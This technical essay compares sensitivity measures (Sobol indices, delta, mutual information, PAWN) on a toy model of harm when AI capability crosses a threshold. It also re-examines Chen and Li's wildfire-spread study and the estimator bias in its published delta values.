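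That is more informative than delta's single number, and the method also handles several outputs at once, such as deaths and financial losses. But it shares two weaknesses with the Sobol indices. The index changes when the output is put on a logarithmic scale, and with squared distances it needs a finite variance. Using plain distance instead requires only a finite mean, so it would work for the Pareto example, but it loses the three-part split. A popular shortcut adds a penalty that speeds up the calculation. Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues show that as the penalty grows, every input's score approaches the maximum, so a heavy penalty makes the inputs hard to rank.

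*Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026) uses these indices to find which choices matter most when mapping sulfate in groundwater, because they capture effects that a variance-based analysis would miss. In *Transport Dependency*, Nies, Staudt and Munk (2025) develop a related measure of dependence. With a suitable cost function, it is also zero exactly when the variables are independent.

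The Cramér–von Mises index also compares cumulative curves. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats it as one of the field's central measures, alongside the Sobol index. The index averages the squared gap between the curves over the whole range of outputs, whereas PAWN takes the largest gap. A difference confined to a few rare outcomes therefore has little effect on the index. Like PAWN, it doesn't change when the output is put on a logarithmic scale.

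All of these give each input one score for the whole model, which may describe a model with two regimes poorly. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose an index of how much the scores vary between regions of the model. They calculate a profile of scores for each region, scaled so that regions are comparable, and average the total variation distance between every pair of profiles. Suppose the cost of a break-in accounts for 80% of the sensitivity below a capability threshold and 30% above it, and the number of attackers accounts for the rest. The distance between the two profiles is then 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kozlova and colleagues find that the index reveals differences between rare regimes that global scores obscure.

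## Why can a threshold make the measures disagree?

A model with three inputs is enough to make the measures disagree, and it is small enough to score by hand. Let yearly harm, in millions of pounds, be

$$Y = \frac{K + E}{4} + 10\,C.$$

$K$ is an ordinary risk factor, such as the number of skilled criminal gangs at work, and takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. $E$ is noise, uniform between 0 and 1, and is not ranked because nobody can learn it in advance. $C$ is 1 if AI capability has passed the threshold, which has probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. All three are independent. Harm is uniform between 0 and 1 below the threshold and between 10 and 11 above it.

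### Scoring the two inputs

This model only adds its inputs together, so first-order and total Sobol indices are equal. The term $(K+E)/4$ has a variance of 1/12, of which $K$ supplies 0.078 and the noise supplies the rest. The term $10C$ has a variance of $100p(1-p)$. Hence

$$S_C = \frac{100\,p(1-p)}{1/12 + 100\,p(1-p)}, \qquad S_K = \frac{0.078}{1/12 + 100\,p(1-p)}.$$

For delta, suppose the analyst learns that capability has crossed the threshold. All the probability on low harm, $1-p$, has to move. If the analyst learns instead that capability has not crossed, $p$ has to move. Weighting each case by its chance gives $\delta_C = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$. Learning $K$ rules out three quarters of the range of harm in each regime, so $\delta_K$ is 0.75 whatever $p$ is. (An input with only a few possible values has no joint density with harm. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment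 independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) deals with such cases by defining delta through the total variation distance, which is what this calculation uses.)

Mean PAWN gives $C$ the same score as delta does, $2p(1-p)$, because learning $C$ moves probability in only one direction. For $K$, the largest gap between the cumulative curves within one regime is 0.75 when $K$ is 0 or 3 and 0.5 when $K$ is 1 or 2, which averages 0.625. Each regime's gap is multiplied by the probability of that regime, and PAWN takes the larger of the two results, so the score of $K$ is 0.625 times the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

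Mutual information is the easiest of the four measures to calculate here. Knowing the harm is enough to determine both $C$ and $K$, so each input's mutual information with the harm equals its own entropy, which is $\ln 4$ (1.39 nats) for $K$ and $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ for $C$.

Each cell below gives the score of $C$ and then that of $K$:

| Measure | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
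| Sobol index | 0.92, 0.07 | 0.991, 0.009 | 0.997, 0.003 |
| Delta | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.06, 1.39 | 0.33, 1.39 | 0.69, 1.39 |
| Mean PAWN | 0.02, 0.62 | 0.18, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.31 |

At even odds, Sobol and PAWN rank the threshold first, while delta and mutual information rank the gangs first. At 1% and 10%, only Sobol ranks the threshold first. The scores are exact, so more Monte Carlo runs would not make the rankings agree.

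### How the ranking depends on the crossing probability

The Sobol index ranks $C$ first for every $p$ between about 0.0008 and 0.9992, PAWN does so only between 0.3125 and 0.6875, and delta and mutual information never do. If $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, $C$ is no longer uncertain and scores zero on all four measures, so they agree. Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, found a similar pattern in a forest fire model, where the measures gave different rankings inside the transition region and identical ones outside it.

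This is partly because $K$ is the only ordinary input and the noise is too small to hide it, so learning $K$ changes the distribution a great deal. Suppose instead that harm below the threshold is the sum of five equally uncertain, normally distributed inputs, with a total standard deviation of 1, and the jump is still 10. Each ordinary input then has a delta of 0.16, as in the example by Borgonovo and colleagues, and a mutual information of 0.11 nats. At $p = 0.1$, the crossing has a delta of 0.18 and a mutual information of 0.33 nats, and all four measures rank it first.

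The measures disagree again at $p = 0.01$. The crossing's Sobol index is still 0.50, against 0.10 for each ordinary input, but its delta and PAWN are only 0.02 and its mutual information is 0.06 nats. The crossover is at a $p$ of about 9% for delta and 2.4% for mutual information. So spreading a model's ordinary uncertainty over many inputs narrows the range of crossing probabilities where the measures disagree, but the remaining range is at small probabilities, where many of the risks that people worry about most would be.

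### Why a rare crossing scores high on one measure only

Every score in the table averages a distance over what the analyst might learn. For the numerator of the Sobol index, as Da Veiga notes, that distance is the squared difference between the means. It is therefore possible to compare the possible answers before averaging them. At $p = 0.01$ they are:

| Change in the distribution of harm | Learning "crossed" (1% chance) | Learning "not crossed" (99% chance) | Learning $K$ (average) |
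|---|---|---|---|
| Squared shift in the mean | 98.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Largest gap between cumulative curves | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Relative entropy (nats) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

In all four rows, "crossed" counts for more than anything the analyst could learn about the gangs, but how much more varies. The analyst has only a 1% chance of hearing "crossed", so it has to count for about a hundred times as much as a typical answer about $K$ to count for more on average. It counts for about 1,250 times as much by squared shift in the mean, 3.3 times as much by relative entropy, and only 1.3 times as much by total variation distance.

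PAWN's ranking changes near $p = 0.5$ for a separate reason. As $p$ approaches 0.5, the score of $C$ rises, as it does under delta, but the score of $K$ also falls. Learning $K$ changes the cumulative curve in two places, once in each regime. PAWN uses only the larger change, while delta adds the two. Splitting the output into two equal regimes therefore halves the PAWN score of an ordinary input, even though that input matters as much as before. This is a reason to distrust a PAWN ranking that puts the threshold first only when $p$ is near 0.5.

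The choice of summary statistic also matters. If the analyst uses PAWN's maximum instead of its mean, $C$ ranks first at every $p$, because its largest gap is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the largest gap for $K$ is three quarters of that. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) treats the summary statistic as an uncertain choice, and repeats its simulations without the maximum to isolate the effect of extreme gaps. In a threshold model, the extreme gap may be exactly what the analyst cares about. But the maximum is too insensitive to $p$, since $C$ would still rank first if the chance of crossing the threshold were one in a billion.

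### The most that a crossing can contribute

Nothing so far explains why delta and mutual information rank $K$ first even at even odds. The reason is that "has capability crossed?" is a yes-or-no question, and these measures limit how much the answer to such a question can score. The limit holds in any model whose output blends two regimes, $F_0$ and $F_1$. Learning that capability has not crossed moves the blend to $F_0$, a total variation distance of $p$ times the distance between the regimes. Learning that it has crossed moves the blend to $F_1$, which is $1-p$ times that distance. Averaging gives

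$$\delta_C = 2p(1-p)\,d_{TV}(F_0, F_1) \;\le\; 2p(1-p) \;\le\; 0.5.$$

Mean PAWN follows the same formula, with the largest gap in place of the total variation distance, so it can't exceed 0.5 either. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of $C$, which is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. An ordinary input with many distinguishable values has no such limit. Even the four values of $K$ are enough to give it a higher delta and higher mutual information than any crossing could have.

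The size of the jump appears in none of these limits. For the Sobol index it is decisive. With a jump of $J$ between the two means, the variance that $C$ explains is $p(1-p)J^2$, so doubling the jump quadruples it. Here is the small model again at $p = 0.01$, with only the jump changed:

| Jump (£ million) | Sobol index, $C$ | Sobol index, $K$ | Delta, $C$ and $K$ | Mutual information, $C$ and $K$ |
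|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.06, 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.06, 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.06, 1.39 |

With a jump of 1, the regimes only just touch, and all four measures rank $K$ first. The Sobol ranking reverses once the jump passes 2.8. At a jump of one million, which means harm of £1 trillion, crossing the threshold accounts for all but about one part in 100 billion of the variance. The other measures do not change, and neither does PAWN, which is not in the table.

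Machine-learning researchers ran into the same ceiling when they sought ways to compare generated images with real ones. At $p = 0.5$, the mutual information of a crossing equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two regimes, a measure these researchers use. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with two parallel lines, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through the example. The divergence is $\ln 2$ at any separation above zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, equals the separation. For bell curves, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows the divergence levelling off near $\ln 2$ as the overlap disappears.

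Sensitivity indices based on the cost of moving probability therefore agree with Sobol indices here. *Neural Conditional Transport Maps* (2025) gives a general form of the index, which divides the average cost of moving probability by the average cost between two independent draws of the output. For the small model at even odds and a jump of 10, $C$ scores 0.95 and $K$ scores 0.002 if the cost is squared distance, and they score 0.97 and 0.06 if it is plain distance. So the disagreement is between measures that count how far harm moves and measures that count only how much probability moves, and these indices belong to the first group even though they compare whole distributions.

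Rahman (2015), in *The f-Sensitivity Index*, objects that when a model adds up inputs with equal variances, every input gets the same Sobol index, whatever the shapes of their distributions. Rahman calls this unrealistic and prefers a family of measures that includes delta and mutual information. The small model produces such a tie with $p = 0.01$ and a jump of 2.8. $C$ and $K$ both have a Sobol index of 0.48, although $C$ is a rare shock and $K$ is an everyday nuisance. Their deltas are 0.02 and 0.75. Rahman is right that the tie hides a real difference, but delta hides one too, because both scores would stay the same if the rare shock cost £1 trillion.

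Both behaviours have drawbacks in a model of catastrophic harm. A measure that ignores the size of a disaster seems to leave out the main reason for studying it. The Sobol index does reflect size, but with a jump of a million it ranks $C$ first unless $p$ is below about one in 13 trillion. Whether the crossing is plausible therefore hardly affects the ranking, which depends on the modeller's figure for the harm beyond the threshold. That figure may well be the least certain number in the model.

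### When the regimes overlap

When the ranges of harm below and above the threshold overlap, the crossing scores lower on every measure, because some levels of harm could have come from either regime. With a jump of 0.5 and $p$ = 0.5, harm in the small model runs from 0 to 1 below the threshold and from 0.5 to 1.5 above it. The scores of $C$ and $K$ are then 0.43 and 0.54 on the Sobol index, 0.25 and 0.63 on delta, 0.35 and 1.04 nats on mutual information, and 0.25 and 0.38 on mean PAWN. All four measures rank $K$ first, including the two that ranked $C$ first when the jump was 10.

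The limits matter well before the regimes separate completely. For two equally likely bell curves of the same width, a second peak starts to appear when the means are two standard deviations apart. At that distance, the crossing has a delta of 0.34 and a Sobol index of 0.50. At four standard deviations, delta is 0.48 and the Sobol index is 0.80. Delta has by then reached 95% of its maximum, so a larger jump would mainly raise the Sobol index.

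Regimes can also overlap because the threshold changes the spread of harm but not its average. More capable AI might help attackers and defenders about equally but make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose harm is uniform between 4.5 and 5.5 below the threshold and between 0 and 10 above it, with even odds of a crossing. The average is 5 in both regimes, so the first-order Sobol index of $C$ is zero. The delta of $C$ is 0.45, its mutual information is 0.53 nats and its mean PAWN is 0.23. Its total Sobol index is 0.40 if one random draw fixes the position of harm within whichever range applies, because the crossing interacts with that draw. Only the first-order index misses the threshold here, the reverse of the main example.

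### When it matters how far past the threshold capability is

$C$ records only whether capability has crossed the threshold. Measuring capability itself gives an analyst at least as much information, and the extra detail can't lower the score. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) proves this for a family of measures built on functions that score forecasts, and it also holds for first-order Sobol indices, delta, mean PAWN and mutual information. If harm jumps by the same amount however far capability is past the threshold, the extra detail doesn't raise the score either, and the limits above still apply to capability.

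The limits on capability's scores are looser when harm depends on how far capability exceeds the threshold. For example, harm beyond the threshold could rise with capability in eight equally likely steps, adding £10 million, £20 million and so on up to £80 million, instead of a fixed £10 million. With $n$ steps, the mutual information of capability is the entropy of the crossing plus $p\ln n$, and its delta is $2p - p^2 - p^2/n$. At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 8$, capability scores 1.73 nats against 1.39 for $K$, so mutual information now ranks capability first. Mean PAWN also ranks it first, by 0.61 to 0.31. Delta still ranks $K$ first, but only by 0.75 to 0.72. Three of the four measures now rank capability first, up from two with the fixed jump.

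Finer steps raise mutual information and delta only slightly when crossing the threshold is rare. At $p = 0.01$, the eight steps raise mutual information from 0.06 to 0.08 nats. Each doubling of the number of steps adds only $p\ln 2$, so mutual information would need more than $10^{57}$ distinguishable steps to overtake $K$. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) contains a similar logarithm. In its examples of steadily rising or falling models, the entropy that one input produces when all the others are known is the input's own entropy plus the average logarithm of the slope. A steeper harm function therefore raises an entropy score slowly, while the variance grows with the square of the slope. Delta cannot exceed $p(2-p)$ however fine the steps are, provided that capability makes no difference to harm below the threshold. At $p = 0.01$ that limit is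 about 0.02.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

So far one input has decided the regime. In practice an analyst may be unsure both of capability, $A$, and of the level at which harm jumps, $T$. A crossing then means that $A$ exceeds $T$, and neither value settles the matter alone. Suppose the analyst's uncertainty about the two is independent and has the same distribution, which can be a bell curve or any other continuous shape. The crossing probability is 0.5. The chance of a crossing once $A$ is known is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the scores easy to work out:

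| Measure | $A$ alone | $T$ alone | $A$ and $T$ together | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Delta | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Mean PAWN | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In this table, "together" means learning both values, so the Sobol entries there count everything the pair explains. The distribution of harm is the same as in the original model at even odds. The only change is that the analyst entered one uncertainty, the crossing, as two inputs, capability and the threshold's position. That change reverses PAWN's ranking, which put the crossing above $K$ and now puts $K$ above both inputs.

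The table also shows an interaction between $A$ and $T$. Each input alone accounts for a third of the variance of the crossing, and their combination accounts for the remaining third, which is included in both total indices. The separate mutual information scores add up to 0.39 nats, and the other 0.31 nats are available only when both values are known. The separate delta scores happen to add up exactly to the joint score, so their sum doesn't reveal the interaction. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) describes higher-order scores of this kind as cumbersome to interpret, which seems fair.

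The joint delta of two independent inputs can exceed the sum of their separate deltas, although Rahman gives an inequality that rules this out. In the earlier example of an attack's start time and duration, both separate deltas are 0 and the joint delta is 1. Rahman's proof assumes that independent inputs stay independent once the output is known, but they usually don't. For example, if harm is high and capability is low, the threshold must be even lower. Small separate deltas for capability and threshold position therefore don't guarantee a small joint delta.

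Interactions dominate when a crossing is unlikely. Suppose harm jumps by 10 only if AI agents are highly capable and defences are weak, and each condition independently has a 10% chance. The crossing probability is then 0.01, as in the first column of the opening table. Capability has a delta of 0.018 and a total Sobol index of 0.84, which means that, on average, 84% of the variance would remain if an analyst knew every input except capability. Its first-order index is only 0.084, slightly above the 0.073 for the number of gangs, $K$, so an analyst who compared first-order indices would conclude that the two inputs matter about equally. Scoring capability and defences as a single group avoids this problem because the pair explains 0.92 of the variance, the same share as $C$ did.

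## What happened when all four were applied to one threshold model?

Chen and Li applied all four measures to Dry Eucalypt, a model fire analysts use to predict how fast a wildfire spreads through Australian eucalypt forest. They also examined the model's transition region. None of the eleven earlier sensitivity studies they list did either, though five of them used models whose formula changes at a threshold. The journal version of their paper came out in 2025.

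The model has only four inputs: wind speed $U$ in km/h, relative humidity $RH$ in per cent, air temperature $T$ in °C, and fuel age $FA$, the number of years in which leaves and bark have built up since the last fire. Its output is the speed of the fire front, $R$, in metres per hour:

$$R = \begin{cases} 30\,\phi & \text{if } U \le 5,\\[2pt] \big[\,30 + h\,(U-5)^{0.858}\,\big]\,\phi & \text{if } U > 5. \end{cases}$$

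The factor $\phi = 18.35\,(2.76 + 0.124\,RH - 0.0187\,T)^{-1.495}$ makes fires spread faster in hot, dry air. The factor $h$ combines several fuel formulas and rises with fuel age, from about 34 at 3.2 years to 40 at 4 years and 46 at 4.8 years. Wind and fuel age have no effect until the wind exceeds 5 km/h.

Chen and Li gave every input a normal distribution and redrew any value that fell outside a set range:

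| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 25 | 4 | 10 to 40 |
| Humidity (%) | 20 | 2 | 14 to 26 |
| Wind (km/h) | varied from 2 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Fuel age (years) | 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 to 6.5 |

They treated the inputs as independent, although they acknowledge that temperature and humidity may be correlated in practice. A standard deviation of 0.5 km/h is also optimistic for a wind forecast. A larger one would raise wind's scores at low mean winds and widen the transition region.

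### The formula bends at 5 km/h but does not jump

The wind threshold at 5 km/h changes the slope of the fire's speed but does not make the speed jump. The term $(U-5)^{0.858}$ is zero when $U$ is 5, so the two formulas give the same speed there. The security team that begins to miss alerts once more than 100 arrive in a day has the same kind of threshold. Chen and Li describe the change at 5 km/h as abrupt, and the speed does rise steeply. With the other inputs at their means, the fire moves at 53 m/h in any wind up to 5 km/h, 63 m/h at 5.1, 71 m/h at 5.2 and 125 m/h at 6. The rise is steepest right at the threshold because the exponent is below 1.

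A jump would give the output two peaks with a valley between them, as in the small model with a jump of 10. The fire model's output has one tall peak near 53 m/h, from all the runs with wind below the threshold, and a long shoulder to the right of it. Runs just past the threshold give much the same result as runs just short of it. The study is good evidence about models in which harm starts to climb at a critical capability, but only indirect evidence about models in which harm jumps there.

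### The sweep from 2 to 8 km/h

Chen and Li increased the mean wind in steps of 0.1 km/h and calculated all four measures at each step. They defined the transition region as mean winds within three standard deviations of the threshold, or 3.5 to 6.5 km/h.

Below 3.5 km/h, all four measures rank humidity first and temperature second, with wind and fuel age close to zero. Above 6.5 km/h they all rank wind first and fuel age second, until the two swap places at about 7.8 km/h.

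The agreement at the low end was close to guaranteed. Only humidity and temperature have any effect there. Both act through the single sum inside $\phi$, and humidity accounts for 92% of that sum's variance, so any reasonable measure would rank humidity first. The agreement at the high end is more informative, because three or four inputs are active and they interact.

Between those limits, wind takes over from humidity at a different point on each measure. The crossing probabilities here follow from the wind's distribution:

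| Measure | Mean wind at which wind overtakes humidity (km/h) | Crossing probability there | Mean wind at which wind's share of importance peaks (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 4.2 | 5% | 5.0 |
| Delta | 4.6 | 21% | 5.4 |
| Mutual information | 4.8 | 34% | 5.4 |
| Mean PAWN | 4.9 | 42% | 5.8 |

As in the small model, the Sobol index ranks the threshold input first while a crossing is still unlikely. The other measures do so only once a crossing is fairly likely. The bend at the threshold explains two differences from the small model. First, the Sobol ranking flips at a crossing probability of about 5% instead of 0.08%, because a wind just above 5 km/h adds little speed, whereas even a very rare crossing in the small model added £10 million. Second, delta and mutual information eventually rank the threshold input first, which they never did in the small model, because the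 fire's speed depends on how far the wind is past the threshold and not only on whether it has passed.

### The scores at 4.7 km/h

Chen and Li examine one setting closely, a mean wind of 4.7 km/h. The wind then has a 27% chance of exceeding the threshold. These are the published scores, with ranks in brackets:

| Input | Total Sobol index | Delta | Mutual information (nats) | Mean PAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
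| Wind | 0.920 (1) | 0.354 (1) | 0.611 (2) | 0.502 (2) |
| Humidity | 0.099 (2) | 0.193 (2) | 0.801 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| Temperature | 0.009 (4) | 0.109 (3) | 0.028 (3) | 0.207 (3) |
| Fuel age | 0.022 (3) | 0.100 (4) | 0.011 (4) | 0.077 (4) |

Mutual information and PAWN order the inputs identically, so the four indices give three different rankings, not the four implied by the abstract. On every measure, the 95% confidence intervals for wind and humidity do not overlap. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the disagreement about which input ranks first, though a bias that affects every run of an estimator could.

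Chen and Li used the total Sobol index because other authors usually compare it with distribution-based measures. The comparison could have been unfair, since only the total index includes every interaction. It makes little difference here because wind's first-order index works out to about 0.87.

### Do the explanations hold up?

To explain the rankings, Chen and Li fixed each input at five values (its mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below it) and recorded how the distribution of fire speeds changed.

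For the Sobol index, they argue that the occasional fast fires supply most of the variance and that fixing the wind eliminates them. The figures support this. The variance of the fire's speed is 246, and it falls to 20 when the wind is fixed at any value below 5 km/h. Fixing humidity at 20% only lowers it to 220, and fixing humidity at a very dry 16% raises it to 306. The same reasoning explains why fuel age outranks temperature only on this measure, since fuel age has no effect in 73% of runs but matters in the fast ones.

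They call the long right-hand side of the distribution "heavily-tailed", which is too strong. Every input has a fixed range, so the fire has a maximum speed. The distribution is therefore skewed but not heavy-tailed in the Pareto sense, and the Sobol indices are well defined.

Chen and Li argue that the Sobol ranking is "radical" and may mislead because it assigns nearly all the importance to wind. This hardly seems a fault in the index.

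Variance falls by 92% when the analyst learns that the wind is below 5 km/h. For someone planning evacuations, the fast fires may well matter most. The main argument against the Sobol ranking is that the other measures produce different rankings, but that doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

The account of mutual information is weaker. Chen and Li write that fixing the wind does little to concentrate the distribution, so entropy hardly falls. Their own figures show otherwise:

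| What the analyst learns | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Wind is any value below 5 km/h | −0.74 |
| Wind is 5.2 km/h | −0.35 |
| Wind is 5.7 km/h | +0.27 |
| Humidity is 16% | −0.52 |
| Humidity is 20% | −0.75 |
| Humidity is 24% | −0.96 |

In nearly three quarters of cases, learning the wind reduces entropy by about as much as learning that humidity is average. Humidity ranks above wind because speeds still vary widely when the wind is above the threshold, depending on fuel age as well as on the air.

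Delta and mutual information are both computed from density curves, but they rank different inputs first. Chen and Li attribute this to the output's range, arguing that fixing the wind at a high value moves the fire into a range of speeds it would otherwise seldom reach, and that delta responds to this while mutual information does not. This explanation cannot be right, because delta stays the same under any increasing transformation of the output. Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, count this property as a practical advantage for outputs that span several orders of magnitude. If an analyst compressed all speeds above 60 m/h into the space between 60 and 61, keeping their order, the range of the fast fires would almost vanish, but delta and mutual information would both stay exactly the same.

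The explanation of PAWN is sound. In 73% of cases, the analyst learns that the wind is below 5 km/h, which shifts the cumulative curve by only about 0.21. Learning the humidity usually shifts it by more. The result also depends on the summary statistic. Chen and Li used the mean, but the documentation of SALib, an open-source Python package for sensitivity analysis, describes the median as the value that analysts typically report. Wind's median would be about 0.21 at this setting no matter how fast fires became above the threshold, because more than half of all winds are below the threshold.

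### Is humidity's delta too low?

Mean PAWN cannot exceed delta if both averages weight an input's values by their probability. In the published table, mean PAWN exceeds delta for three of the four inputs. Humidity is the worst case, with a mean PAWN of 0.605 and a delta of 0.193. Either PAWN's average used other weights or the reported delta values are too low, and both seem to be true.

Wind's published mean PAWN score, 0.502, is too high for the intervals to have been weighted by their probabilities. Wind has no effect below the threshold, so neither its delta nor a correctly weighted mean PAWN can exceed $p(2-p)$, which is 0.47 when $p$ is 0.27. Chen and Li divided each input's values into ten intervals. If those intervals were equally wide instead of equally likely, about four of the ten would lie above 5 km/h, and rare strong winds would get too much weight. An approximate calculation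 on that basis gives wind a score of 0.48, close to the published one. With weights that follow the probabilities, wind scores about 0.33 and humidity about 0.40, so humidity still ranks first.

Reweighting PAWN brings its values for wind and temperature back into line with their deltas, but humidity's corrected PAWN is still twice its published delta. A direct check also suggests that humidity's published delta is too low. If humidity is fixed at 20%, only temperature can change the fire's speed in the runs with wind below 5 km/h, and the standard deviation of speed in those runs falls from 4.4 to 1.3 m/h. The share of all runs within 2 m/h of the central speed, 53 m/h, rises from about 27% to 66%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.38. A humidity of 20% is roughly the least informative value, because a higher or lower one would shift the peak as well as narrow it. The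 average over all values must therefore be larger than 0.38, and so larger than wind's published delta of 0.354.

Carrying the calculation through for every value of humidity and wind, with the same formula and distributions, gives these approximate scores:

| Measure | Published: wind, humidity | Recalculated: wind, humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.35, 0.19 | 0.35, 0.48 |
| Mean PAWN | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.33, 0.40 |

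Wind's delta is unchanged and humidity's more than doubles, which reverses the ranking.

The likely cause is the software. Chen and Li estimated delta from 5,000 runs with SALib. They don't give the version, but a copy of the code that the Fedora Project distributes shows the method, and SALib's current documentation cites the same estimator. The code sorts the runs by the input's value and divides them into classes, 18 for a sample of this size. It then draws a density curve for each class by kernel smoothing, which replaces each run with a small bell curve and adds the bell curves up. Their width depends on the spread of the whole class, including the few fast fires. For humidity, they are about 5 m/h wide, four times the width of the peak the method is supposed to detect.

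After smoothing, the peak for a known humidity is about as wide as the peak for all runs together, so the estimate misses the narrowing and captures only the shift in position. A rough calculation from the shift alone gives humidity a delta between 0.18 and 0.19, almost exactly the published figure. Smoothing affects the estimate for wind much less, because the classes below 5 km/h contain no fast fires and so get narrow bell curves.

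The same method also inflates small scores. It smooths each class more heavily than the full sample, so even an input with no effect would get a delta of about 0.09. The published deltas for temperature (0.109) and fuel age (0.100) are barely above that.

Chen and Li checked convergence by repeating each estimate 100 times at several sample sizes, and the rankings stayed the same. But this check can't reveal an error that every repetition shares. The width of the bell curves shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of runs, so making them as narrow as the humidity peak would take about a thousand times as many runs in each class. The code's bootstrap correction, which compares the estimate with estimates from resampled data, doesn't help either, because the resampled data are smoothed in the same way.

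Delta's ranking at 4.7 km/h should be treated as unsettled until someone reruns the model with a finer estimator, although the calculation strongly suggests that humidity ranks first. If so, delta, mutual information and PAWN all give the same order (humidity, wind, temperature, fuel age), and only the Sobol index ranks wind first. The point at which wind overtakes humidity on delta would move from 4.6 to roughly 4.8 km/h, the same as for mutual information, leaving no difference between the two for the output's range to explain. The remaining disagreement would be between the Sobol index, which measures how much faster the fires get, and the other three, which measure only how much probability moves.

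### What to make of the advice

Chen and Li recommend mutual information for analysts who care about how concentrated the output is, delta for those who care about its range, and PAWN for those who care about its cumulative curve. They suggest that variance-based indices may be a poor basis for decisions in the transition region, but allow that such indices may suit a report about central tendency.

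Choosing a measure to suit the purpose is sensible, but most of these recommendations don't work well. Delta ignores how far apart the speeds are, so it would be of little use to someone who cares about the range of outcomes. The recommendation for PAWN doesn't identify a separate purpose, because a density curve and a cumulative curve contain the same information. Only the recommendation for mutual information follows from what the measure computes. The warning against variance seems backwards for anyone mainly worried about the rare fast fire.

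### Has anyone repeated the study?

The closest thing to a replication is an earlier study by KC, Aryal and colleagues (2021), *Global sensitivity analysis for uncertainty quantification in fire spread models*, which applied Sobol indices, PAWN and two other methods to Dry Eucalypt and a second fire model, Rothermel. According to Chen and Li, the wind speeds in that study were always above 5 km/h, so the threshold had no effect. KC and colleagues concluded that PAWN is preferable when computing time is limited and that variance-based indices give more detail, but neither conclusion concerns the transition region.

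Chen and Li analysed a second model with a threshold and put the results in an online supplement. They present this analysis as a sign that their findings generalise, but the article reports none of its scores. They also conclude that the findings still need checking on a wider set of models. If the second analysis used the same delta estimator, it could have the same bias wherever a narrow peak sits beside a long shoulder.

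No independent rerun of the transition region seems to have appeared. One would take little work, since the model is a few lines of arithmetic and Chen and Li have published their code. It should use a different estimator. Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, propose estimating such measures from cumulative curves when outputs span orders of magnitude. With only four inputs, an analyst could also skip sampling and integrate the densities numerically.

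## How much of the disagreement is estimation error?

Humidity's published delta in the fire model is probably biased, meaning that its error recurs in every sample. Scores can also be noisy, meaning that they vary from one random sample to the next. A threshold can increase both the bias and the noise of an estimator, the formula that turns a limited number of model runs into a score. The small model with a jump of £10 million is a convenient test because its exact scores are known. In that model, $C$ records whether capability has crossed the threshold and $K$ is the number of criminal gangs.

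### Sobol indices when crossings are rare

Analysts usually estimate Sobol indices from paired runs. The computer draws two independent tables of input values, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. For each input, it copies table $A$ but takes that input's column from $B$, then runs the model on the copy, $A_B^{(i)}$. Each row of the copy differs from the same row of $A$ only in input $i$. The Jansen estimator of the total index averages the squared differences:

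$$\hat T_i = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)}.$$

At $p = 0.001$ the exact total indices are 0.55 for $C$ and 0.43 for $K$. A table of 1,000 draws contains one crossing on average, and more than a third of such tables contain none. The estimates depend almost entirely on how many crossings happen to turn up in the two tables:

| Crossings in both tables | Chance | Estimate for $C$ | Estimate for $K$ |
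|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.71 | 0.28 |

About four analyses in ten would therefore wrongly rank the gangs first. The usual way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which resamples the existing runs with replacement and recalculates the score each time. But if the original runs contain no crossing, which is when the bootstrap would be most useful, the resampled runs contain none either, and the interval for $C$ has both ends at zero.

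Estimating the variance contributed by crossings to within roughly 10% takes about 100 crossings, which means 100,000 draws at $p = 0.001$. An analyst who can tell from the inputs which draws will cross needs fewer draws if they run each regime separately and weight the results by $p$ and $1-p$.

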